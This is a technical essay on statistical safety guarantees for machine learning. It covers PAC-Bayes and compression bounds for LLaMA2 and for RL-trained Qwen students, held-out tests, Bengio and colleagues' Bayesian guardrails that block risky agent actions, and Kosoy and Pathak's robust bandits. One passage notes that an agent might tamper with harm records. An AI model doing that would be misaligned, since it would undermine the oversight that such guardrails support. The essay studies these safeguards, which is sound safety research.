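Suppose the team gives half the prior to a cut-off that worked well on last year's mail and divides the rest equally among the other 999. With 10,000 messages and δ at 5%, that cut-off has a margin of 1.4 points. If the learner chooses another cut-off, the margin is 2.3 points, compared with 2.2 if all 1,000 had equal shares. Even a cut-off with a prior probability of one in a million would have a margin of only 2.9 points.

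The agents discussed earlier needed a prior that gave the true environment some probability. Here the prior only divides up the chance of failure, and the proof does not use a true rule. A poor prior makes the bound looser but never false. At worst, the learner picks a rule with a prior probability of zero, and the bound is infinite. The team can break the guarantee only by choosing the prior after seeing the data, because it could then give almost all the probability to whichever rule happened to do best on the sample.

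For neural networks, a useful prior gives more probability to models with short descriptions. If a compression program fixed in advance can store model h in C(h) bits, there is a prior for which ln(1/P(h)) is at most C(h)·ln 2 + 2 ln C(h). The second term accounts for marking where the description ends. A network that fits its data well and compresses to a small file therefore has a good bound, however many parameters it had during training.

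### The general form

A network's weights can vary continuously, and a prior spread over all their values gives any exact setting a probability of zero. Compression avoids this problem by rounding the weights, which leaves a finite class. The general PAC-Bayes theorem instead replaces the single network with a distribution Q over networks, called the posterior, and the user draws a network from Q to make each prediction. The penalty ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the prior,

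KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q,

with densities in place of probabilities for continuous weights. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that P considered unlikely.

Suppose the prior for each weight is uniform between −1 and 1. If the posterior confines a weight to an interval 0.02 wide, the weight adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the divergence. An interval 1 wide adds only ln 2, or 0.7. A network therefore has a tighter bound if large changes to its weights hardly affect its error, because the posterior can then be broad.

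Let r(Q) and R(Q) be the average sample error and true error of networks drawn from Q. In the version that Foong and colleagues give, every posterior Q satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where kl(q, p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1−q)·ln((1−q)/(1−p)). The bound on the true error is the largest R(Q) that satisfies this. Because kl(q, p) is at least 2(q−p)², it follows that R(Q) is at most r(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)), which has the same shape as the bound for a finite class. This simpler form is much looser when errors are rare. If the right-hand side of the theorem is 0.01 and the networks make no errors on the sample, the theorem limits the true error to 1%, and the simpler form to 7%.

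Companies usually deploy one fixed network, which could be worse than the average network drawn from Q. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, say that this makes the classical theorem unusable in many practical situations. Their method for bounding the error of a single predictor gives bounds up to twice as tight as those of popular alternatives, but sometimes reduces accuracy. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that one standard way of converting a PAC-Bayes bound into a bound for a single network gives a result no tighter than uniform convergence, an older approach that bounds the worst gap between sample and true error over a whole set of networks. Compression bounds don't need this conversion because they apply directly to a single rounded network.

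### From handwritten digits to LLaMA2-70B

For many years these theorems gave vacuous bounds for networks of realistic size. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what were, to their knowledge, the first nonvacuous bounds for trained networks with more parameters than training examples. They trained networks with millions of parameters on a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of tens of thousands of handwritten digits, then searched around each trained network for a broad posterior that made the bound as small as possible. The bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while bounds from held-out data were around 3%. They wanted to explain why such networks generalise at all, and any bound well below 50% was progress towards that.

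*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression to extend the approach to ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The first bounds for language models came in 2023 and treated each training document as one example. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so the bounds were useful only for versions of GPT-2 compressed so severely that they produced ungrammatical text.

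*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens (words or parts of words) instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. But at each position, the difference between the model's loss on the actual token and its expected loss given the preceding text has mean zero given that text. Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum of these differences is likely to drift from zero. The sample size in the bound then rises to 1.2 trillion, the number of tokens in the Amber dataset.

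With so many tokens, a model can be much larger and still have a useful bound. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to two bits each. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the bound on the average loss was 6.39 bits per token, against 14.97 for random guessing. Its first choice for the next token was guaranteed to be wrong at most 58% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model had better guarantees, 4.28 bits and 48%, although the larger model fits the text better. The larger model takes up about 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on its error rate, compared with about 6 for the smaller one.

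We can infer little from these figures about how either model will handle a new prompt. The bound limits the model's average loss when the process that wrote the text generates a new next token for each context already in the data. If a document contains the words "the nurse gave the patient a dose of", the bound covers the other drugs that might have followed, but not a sentence about another patient that appears nowhere in the data. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound does not ensure generalization "on data with contexts that are different".

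Lotfi and colleagues argue that the quantity is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts and a model cannot predict new ones by memorising the old. They also estimated it for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support for a guarantee, since larger models in one family tend to improve on every measure together. People who use a chatbot mostly write new contexts, so this bound could not support a premise about deployment in a safety case. The bound is better suited to their other application, antibody design, because biologists start from known sequences and ask the model for changes.

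In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. For a typical model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, they put the guaranteed loss about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token above the training loss of about 2 nats. They call the variation a "model realizability term" because it could fall to zero if the class contained a model with no loss. No model can achieve this on natural text, which is partly unpredictable, but the bound still improves as models get closer to the best possible predictions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their result, too, covers only fresh tokens in the training contexts, and that the quality of the text a model writes may matter more than its loss on text written by others.

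### Two kilobytes of learned change

Zhu and colleagues study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known solutions or coding problems with tests. They count each prompt as one example, so their bound covers new prompts from the same distribution.

A language model's answers are random, so the reward depends on the answer drawn as well as on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues separate the two with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, they divide the model's score for every possible token by the sampling temperature, add random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and choose the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the distributions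 of prompts and noise are the same for every model.

Hoeffding's inequality with a weighted union bound now works twice, once for the m training prompts and once for the noise behind the n answers to each prompt. Let r(h) be the average reward over all these answers and R(h) the expected reward on a new prompt, with rewards between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1−δ, every model h satisfies

R(h) ≥ r(h) − (1 + 1/√n)·√((C(h)·ln 2 + 2 ln C(h) + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

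With 64 answers to each prompt, the randomness of the answers increases the penalty by only an eighth. C(h) is the number of bits needed to describe how h differs from the original model. The original weights add nothing to C(h), because they were fixed before this training began.

Suppose a company has 500,000 prompts and can accept a penalty of 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Ignoring the smaller terms, C(h)·ln 2 can be at most 2 × 500,000 × 0.1² = 10,000, so C(h) can be at most about 14,400 bits. That is 1.8 kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text. A model with four billion 16-bit weights takes up 8 gigabytes. Engineers often fine-tune such models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights called an adapter. According to Zhu, Alur and Kang's blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026),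 even the smallest standard adapter is more than 500 times too large. Because the penalty depends on the ratio of bits to prompts, the company would need about 250 million prompts to use one.

Reinforcement learning works poorly with so few adjustable numbers, because each answer yields only one reward. Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a teacher, using an ordinary adapter with no limit on its size. They then train a student by changing only 16 numbers for each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities guide it at every token. Zhu and colleagues then round each number to one of five values and compress the list. The teacher's size doesn't affect the bound, which depends only on the finished student and its rewards. They tried ten settings for the number of values, kept the best, and added four bits to the description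 to cover that choice.

They applied this method to Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in four domains. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their changes took up 430 to 1,000 bytes. To save computing time, Zhu and colleagues estimated each student's average reward from 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. Putting the published sizes into their formula, with δ at 5%, gives the following margins between a student's measured and guaranteed accuracy.

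| Domain | Training prompts | Size of the change (bits) | Penalty for size and random answers (points) | Total margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

These agree with the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the students had learned something that carries over to new prompts. Without the teacher, the guarantees were 15 points lower on average, and with the smallest standard adapter they were vacuous at every level of rounding.

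Developers can bound a different quantity from the one they trained on. In the database domain, Zhu and colleagues trained with rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but bounded plain accuracy. A safety team could likewise bound the share of answers that break a rule, if it fixed in advance a program that reliably detects violations. For most harms, such a program is harder to write than one that checks a sum.

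### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers only the student. The teacher is more accurate, but its adapter is thousands of times larger, so it has no useful bound. A company that wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the less accurate model. Zhu and colleagues also note that many models in use are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that such small changes are enough at that scale.

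The training prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. Prompts that a company collects from one month of customer requests may roughly satisfy this assumption for the following month. The assumption fails if customers change what they ask once they see what the model can do. Zhu and colleagues exclude live tools and other environments that change between training and deployment, and they say that their bounds do not hold in a new domain without labelled data from that domain.

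The original model can be left out of the bit count only if its developers fixed it without using the training prompts. The four domains rely on public datasets, many of which predate the February 2026 release of Qwen3.5-4B. If some of these prompts were in the data used to build the model, the prior was not independent of the sample, and the theorem does not strictly apply. This objection does not affect the LLaMA2 bounds, because they count every weight in the model. A company can avoid the problem by using private prompts that it collected after the original model's release.

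### Comparison with a held-out test

Zhu and colleagues' theorem for new domains shows how much of the margin comes from reusing the training data. Suppose a company has m′ labelled prompts from the place where it will use the model, and chose the model without looking at them. The union bound is no longer necessary, because only one model needs a margin. Every term with C(h) disappears, and the penalty is

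(1 + 1/√n′)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2m′)),

where n′ is the number of answers to each prompt. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers, this comes to 2.4 points, whatever the size of the model.

Zhu and colleagues used the theorem to test each student in the other three domains. None of the twelve bounds was vacuous, and nine were above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics did best, with a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's accuracy. The database student's guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was about 4 points below the original model's. The company has simply tested the model again on labelled data from the new setting, and the theorem transfers no guarantee from the training distribution to the new one.

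If the new distribution is the same as the old, this is an ordinary held-out test, and it gives a much tighter guarantee than the PAC-Bayes bound. Matching the margin of 10.9 points in the mathematics domain would take about 200 held-out prompts, and matching the 6.0 points in the database domain would take about 660. In all four domains, the company would need to hold out less than 0.1% of its prompts. It could also test the teacher, which is more accurate, and deploy it with a stronger guarantee.

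Held-out testing also gives a tighter bound when failures are rare. If the programming student had answered every training prompt once without a failure, the kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound would limit its failure rate to about 0.5%. Answering 4,096 held-out prompts without a failure would limit it to 0.07%.

PAC-Bayes bounds let developers compare as many models as they like on the training data. A held-out test can also allow for many comparisons, with a modestly wider margin. For one model and one answer per prompt, 4,096 held-out prompts give a margin of 1.9 points. If a team picks the best of 50 models on the same prompts, a union bound raises the margin to 2.9 points, and for a million models it would be 4.5. These wider margins are valid only if the team fixes the list of candidates before it sees any test results. A team that repeatedly adjusts its models in response to one test set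 can't rely on them, and a PAC-Bayes bound on the training data could then be the more trustworthy evidence.

PAC-Bayes might do better when data is very scarce, because setting examples aside for a test then does more harm to learning. Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification tasks with 30 to 60 examples. To see how tight the bounds could be, they used meta-learning, in which a network learns from many similar tasks, to optimise the prior, the learning method and the form of the bound. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff bound, a common but slightly loose way of analysing a held-out test, but the exact binomial bound gave better guarantees than either.

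Part of the reason is that PAC-Bayes bounds remain looser than held-out test bounds even if the posterior equals the prior and nothing has been learned. With 30 examples, no errors and δ at 5%, an exact binomial test limits the error rate to 9.5%. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound gives 16.4%, because of the term ln(2√n). Foong and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes will need a new proof technique to compete with the best held-out tests on small datasets. A team with a few dozen harmful examples is therefore still likely to get its best guarantee by holding some of them out.

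### Easy problems with no useful bound

A PAC-Bayes bound can also be vacuous for a problem that is easy to learn. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves this for thresholds on a line, the same kind of rule as the email filter's cut-offs. Suppose every point up to some threshold has one label and every point beyond it has the other. A learner that picks any threshold consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 of them to be right more than three quarters of the time, with 99% confidence, however many possible thresholds there are.

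Livni and Moran show that, for any learning algorithm and sample size, there is a distribution on which the PAC-Bayes bound fails. With probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the learner's error exceeds 1/4 or its KL divergence from the prior is arbitrarily large. This holds for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution. The learner's threshold depends on exactly where the sample points near the boundary fall, and a long enough line has too many possible positions for a single prior to give them all a reasonable probability. The bound fails even though the problem is realizable, meaning that the class contains the true threshold.

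The theorem requires the hard distribution to be chosen after the algorithm. If the designer knows the distribution of inputs beforehand, a short list of well-spaced thresholds is nearly as good as the full set, and an equal prior over the list gives a useful bound. The theorem also matters only for extremely long lines, because the sample size it shows to be necessary grows with the number of times one must take the logarithm of the line's length to bring it down to 1. That number is 5 for a line with 2^64 points, which is how many values a 64-bit integer can take, so the theorem is not a practical concern for the email filter with its 1,000 cut-offs.

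Reviewers of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) objected that Livni and Moran had used a PAC-Bayes bound that was far from the tightest. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, Livni and Moran replied that Matthias Seeger's tighter bound can also fail. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) avoids this failure with a conditional bound, in which the prior may depend on a sample of 2n points, n of which are randomly selected for training. Thresholds can label 2n points on a line in at most 2n+1 ways, so a prior over those labellings has a penalty of about ln(2n+1), however long the line is. This restores useful bounds for thresholds and other classes already shown to be learnable.

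*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves a more general result for large networks. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. When a network has many more parameters than training examples, no bound computed from the training set and the trained network alone can be uniformly tight. The same training set and network can arise under one distribution where the network generalises and another where it does not, so a bound that is valid for both must be loose for the first. Bounds that also take the learning algorithm into account face a similar limit if the algorithm does well on certain distributions. Neither result rules out a tight bound in a particular case, and the bounds for the compressed students are nearly tight. Held-out tests avoid the limit because they use data from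 outside the training set.

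## The case for keeping a model class

Held-out tests, conformal thresholds and PAC-Bayes guarantees all bound a predictor's average error on cases like those its developers have sampled. But an agent's actions can lead to situations that nobody has sampled. Some researchers therefore keep a class of hypotheses about the environment and assume that one of them is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the class contains a complete true theory, and uses this to bound the probability that a given action causes harm. Kosoy and Pathak assume only that the class contains a true partial description, and bound the reward that an agent loses while it learns.

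### Good predictions and bad choices

A Bayesian learner predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis even if no hypothesis is true, but it may still choose badly. Suppose a delivery robot can take the stairs, which works 60% of the time, or the lift, which works 90% of the time. Every hypothesis in its class has the correct success rate for the stairs but a rate of 30% for the lift. The robot therefore always takes the stairs, and it predicts the results as well as possible. But it fails 40% of the time instead of 10%, and because it never takes the lift, it never gets the data that would reveal the error.

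Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar trap, in which an agent wrongly expects an action to turn out badly, avoids it, and may never get the feedback that would correct the mistake. If the robot's prior gave the correct hypothesis a weight of 1%, the robot could escape by Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting on it. It would take the lift about once in a hundred trips and soon learn that the lift is better.

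The limit on predictive loss also allows a large error about a single event. In the earlier example, where the hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a thousand, the learner could incur the entire permitted loss of 6.9 at once by giving a probability of 0.1% to an explosion that the hypothesis predicted with certainty. A system that has to prevent explosions needs to consider the credible hypothesis that gives an explosion the highest probability, as well as the average prediction.

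### A harm bound for every context

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it and blocks the action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the hypotheses, which they call theories, to a committee of experts, one of whom is right. Nobody knows which one, so the safe course is to use the highest risk estimate, after allowing for how well each theory fits the data.

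Each theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and a probability of harm to every context x, which is a situation plus a proposed action. The class is finite or countable, and the true theory has a prior weight π* above zero. Let w be the true theory's posterior weight. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies w by p*(z)/m(z), where p*(z) is the probability the true theory assigned to z and m(z) is the average of the probabilities all the theories assigned to z, weighted by their posteriors.

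The inverse, 1/w, therefore changes by a factor of m(z)/p*(z). Since observations come from the true theory, the average of this factor is the sum of p*(z)·m(z)/p*(z) over the possible observations. This is a sum of the values m(z), which cannot exceed 1, so 1/w never rises on average. According to Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Here the starting value is 1/π*. So, with probability at least 1−δ,

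w ≥ δ·π* at all times.

Now let wᵢ be the current posterior weight of theory i, and let hᵢ(x) be the probability of harm that it gives in context x. For the true theory, this probability is h*(x). The product w·h*(x) is at most the largest of the products wᵢ·hᵢ(x), because the true theory is one of the theories compared. Dividing by w gives

h*(x) ≤ maxᵢ wᵢ·hᵢ(x) / (δ·π*).

With probability at least 1−δ, this holds at every time and in every context simultaneously. The proof does not assume independent or exchangeable data, so the observations can depend on what the AI system did earlier, and the context can be entirely new.

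Suppose a cleaning robot has only ever mopped floors, and someone asks it to mix two cleaning products. One theory predicts that the mixture will give off poisonous gas and another that it will be harmless, but both fit the mopping records equally well. More mopping therefore doesn't change the ratio of their weights from the one set by the prior, and the gas theory continues to affect the bound. A conformal threshold calibrated on the mopping records does not give this protection, because mixing chemicals is not exchangeable with mopping. But the protection comes entirely from the prior, so there would be none if the prior had left out the gas theory.

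The same reasoning applies to faulty records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it, and their predictions agree as long as the recording works. A cautious enough guardrail accounts for both theories, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harm under the true theory. A calibration set, by contrast, contains only the recorded labels.

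### The cost of a small prior weight

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound multiplies wᵢ·hᵢ(x), a theory's posterior weight times its predicted probability of harm, by 1/(0.01 × 0.05), or 2,000. A theory with a posterior weight of one in 10,000 that predicts harm with certainty then raises the bound to 20%. The robot can show that an action has at most a 1% risk only if wᵢ·hᵢ(x) is at most five in a million for every theory. The same limit applies after the robot has identified the true theory beyond doubt, so even then it could not certify an action whose real risk was one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier can push the bound far above 1, which makes it vacuous.

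They also show that the limit on the posterior cannot be tightened. Suppose a rival theory predicts the first observation with certainty, the true theory gives it probability δ, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, the true theory's weight falls to about δ times its prior, and further data cannot raise it.

A stronger version of the bound has no multiplier. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and lists each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is below δ·π*, then with probability at least 1−δ the true theory always stays on the list, so the true risk is at most the highest risk under any listed theory. In the example, α must be below 0.0005. If α is 0.0004 and the leading theory has half the posterior weight, the list could contain up to about 1,700 theories, and any one of them could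 block an action.

The list comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which describes a learner that imitates a human demonstrator and often hands the decision back when the listed models of the demonstrator disagree. In a toy example, the learner chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models. Over 20 runs, it asked for help in an average of about 490 of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true model. Programmers will have to estimate that weight, and the guarantee no longer holds if they overestimate it badly.

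The estimate matters most for very general classes of theories. A common prior for computer programs halves the weight for every extra bit of length, so a true theory that takes 100 bits to write down would have a weight of about 2^−100 and a multiplier of about 2.5 × 10^31. In a PAC-Bayes bound, a rule with the same prior weight would have a margin of only 6 percentage points on 10,000 messages, because the prior enters that bound through its logarithm. A small prior weight loosens the PAC-Bayes bound much less because that bound covers only the average error on similar messages, whereas the Bayesian bound covers every action separately and allows the data to change.

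When the data are independent draws from one distribution, Bengio and colleagues prove a tighter bound. The true theory eventually outweighs all the others, and the theory with the largest wᵢ·hᵢ(x) then gives an upper limit on the risk without any multiplier. Their theorem does not specify how much data this takes.

They tested several guardrails in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a set level causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent began by assigning equal probability to 1,024 descriptions of the rewards, one of which was true. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged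 the risk over the posterior. With δ at 5%, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, so an agent with the full guarantee would probably have been close to useless in this game.

### When the true theory is missing

If π* is zero, the proof fails at the first step because 1/w starts out infinite. The last step also fails because the theories being compared no longer include the true one, so the largest wᵢ·hᵢ(x) may be unrelated to the real risk.

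Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones. Suppose one lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the learner starts with equal belief in each. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by nine, and every tail divides them by nine. The odds swing back and forth forever, and the learner becomes almost certain of each coin infinitely many times.

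Now suppose an action causes harm if the next toss is tails. Each theory has a prior weight of 0.5, so with δ at 5% a user could set α at 0.02. After two heads, the second coin has a posterior weight of 1/82, or 1.2%, and drops off the list. The guardrail then puts the risk at 10%, but the true risk is 50%. Unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, a Bayesian harm bound whose prior omits the truth can be false without showing any sign of the error.

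### Safety relative to the posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network, the Predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, given a fixed dataset. They call it disinterested because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimates, would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

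They define a Predictor as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers. The probabilities in this definition are those of the ideal posterior, not the true ones. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most C·R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any one level of training loss, and C is the most by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

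Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and they offer the figure only as an illustration. But a single flaw in how a network models vulnerable people could cause all 10,000 errors, so the real share could be far larger. They also say that R and C cannot be computed directly in practice, and that experiments can refute a claim that R is small but cannot certify it on their own. A safety case could therefore use the theorem to structure its argument, but it would have no number to put in it.

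Measuring harm by the posterior removes the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment, because the Predictor only has to match a target that the prior and the dataset already determine. The paper leaves open whether the posterior gives real hazards a realistic probability. If nothing in the data suggests that two cleaning products react, the posterior might put the chance of poisonous gas at one in a million. A Predictor that approves the mixture is then not dangerous by the paper's definition, even if the gas would kill someone. The paper also assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be adequate, but that assumption also defines harm by the posterior. A developer would still need evidence that the posterior is close to the truth about the hazards that matter.

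The paper requires the class of models to contain a correct one, although the proof of the safety theorem never uses this requirement. Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by appealing to the Church–Turing thesis, the view that a computer program can carry out any effective calculation. Their class includes programs of any length, so it should include every known scientific model. But a class this large gives the true program little prior weight, and exact Bayesian updating over it is intractable. A practical system would have to approximate the posterior, and could easily miss the true program.

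### Why agents get few agnostic guarantees

In supervised learning, a single labelled example tests every rule in the class at once. A message marked as fraud shows which of the email filter's 1,000 cut-offs would have caught it. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) explains that a class is learnable without realizability exactly when its VC dimension is finite, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its rules can label in every possible way. Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the sample is then close to optimal.

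An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If a task involves 30 yes-or-no decisions, random choices match a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) on all of them about once in a billion attempts. The agent must explore deliberately and, when making a decision, allow for its own later mistakes.

Li studies how much data an agent needs to find nearly the best policy in a class that may not contain an optimal one. Even if the agent can return to earlier states and try again, the amount needed in the worst case depends on what Li calls the class's spanning capacity, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Li also proves that learning a policy can take exponentially many samples even in environments where one modest spread of data would cover everywhere the policies might go. Methods that estimate the value of each action can take advantage of such environments,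 but they usually assume that the true values are in their class. If the agent can't return to earlier states, even a small spanning capacity does not ensure efficient learning.

Agnostic guarantees are also weak in bandit problems, where each choice has an immediate result and no lasting effect. These guarantees limit regret, which is how much less reward a learner earns than some standard. According to Kosoy and Pathak, agnostic regret grows with the square root of the number of policies, and guarantees can be impossible for infinite classes. Ignoring constants, the regret bound over T rounds with N policies is √(NT). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 3,200 for a class of 1,000 policies. For a class of a million, it is 100,000, which is more than all the reward available. By comparison, going from 1,000 cut-offs to a million would have raised the email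 filter's margin only from 2.3 to 3.0 points.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Pathak work with robust bandits, in which a hypothesis may leave some things unspecified. For each option x, a hypothesis h gives a convex set h(x) of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. Convexity means that the set includes every mixture of its members. In each round the learner picks an option, and an adversary then picks any distribution in the true hypothesis's set for that option. The adversary stands for everything the hypothesis does not specify, including opponents who can predict the learner's moves.

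An option's guaranteed value is its lowest expected reward under any distribution in its set. Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any option under the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is

T·V* − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose the true hypothesis is that the delivery robot succeeds between 60% and 80% of the time on the stairs, and between 50% and 95% of the time in the lift, depending on who gets in its way. The guaranteed values are 60% and 50%, so V* is 60%. A robot that always takes the stairs and succeeds 60% of the time has no regret, even if it would have succeeded 95% of the time in the lift. An agnostic guarantee would require it to come close to 95%. The robust standard is easier to meet because it requires only the success rate the robot could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis.

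Kosoy and Pathak's main result covers the case where options are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the option to the average outcome. An equation might fix the total of parcels delivered and parcels returned, but not the split between them.

The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of option and average outcome it considers possible. It picks the option with the best guaranteed reward according to the ellipsoid, repeats it many times and averages the outcomes. If the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward was at least about V*. If it falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can only be about log T of them. The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis,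 but it doesn't need to learn about outcomes that the adversary never produces.

In the simplest version, the learner plays an option n times before deciding whether to update. The average of n outcomes has an error of about 1/√n, so the learner loses about T/√n over T rounds, plus up to about n each time it has to enlarge the ellipsoid. Setting n to T^(2/3) balances these two losses and gives a regret of about T^(2/3). A better version checks after every outcome and stops as soon as the evidence against the ellipsoid is strong enough, which reduces the regret to about √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the two researchers' notes. Over a million rounds, the improvement lowers the average loss per round from about 0.01 to 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

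The algorithm runs in polynomial time, and no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with a known lower bound. But small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex (for example, the set of probability distributions over several categories), letting the options form a polytope (a shape with flat faces, such as a cube), or letting the chosen option change how the equations weigh the outcomes. An efficient learner for any of these cases would yield an efficient randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, a class that includes many scheduling and packing problems.

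In Kosoy and Pathak's cube example, finding the best option is hard even for a learner that has been told the true hypothesis. A cube in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2^n corners. Each corner stands for a way of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups, and its guaranteed reward increases with the number of links between the groups. Finding the best option therefore means finding the division that cuts the most links, which is the NP-hard problem MAX-CUT. In another of their examples, the best option is obvious once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

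These results concern how running time grows with problem size, so they do not rule out fast methods for small problems. But they suggest that a useful class of partial hypotheses will need a carefully chosen structure. Even a delivery that can be on time, late or lost has outcomes in a simplex.

### How much a true partial description demands

Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that one hypothesis in their class still has to be true. This assumption is stronger the more the hypothesis specifies. "The stairs work between 0% and 100% of the time" is always true but guarantees nothing. "At least 60%" does give a guarantee, but if the rate drops to 40% during a week of building work, the hypothesis is false and the regret bound no longer applies. An engineer can widen the range to make the hypothesis more likely to be true, but this lowers V*. A complete theory can't be widened this way because it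 has to give the right probability for everything the agent might observe.

Partial descriptions also avoid some of the reasons for doubting realizability. An agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains it, but it can represent the fact that a locked door stops intruders whatever they are thinking. It also does not need a grain of truth about its opponents' strategies, because the hypothesis can leave their behaviour open. The description must still be correct in every round about whatever it specifies. This is much weaker than full realizability, but it is still an assumption about the deployment environment that past data can refute but not prove.

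Partial descriptions could support harm bounds too. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues lists this as an open problem, partly because a complete theory is usually too large to compute with. Ville's inequality suggests one approach. The learner forecasts each observation by any method it likes. It discards a partial description if its forecasts ever give the observations so far a probability at least 1/δ times the highest probability they have under any distribution the description allows. A true description allows the true distribution, so the chance of ever discarding it is at most δ. While it remains, the risk of an action is at most the highest risk that any remaining description allows. This bound needs no prior weight on the truth. But if a remaining description doesn't constrain chemical reactions, the bound on the risk of mixing cleaning products is 100%.

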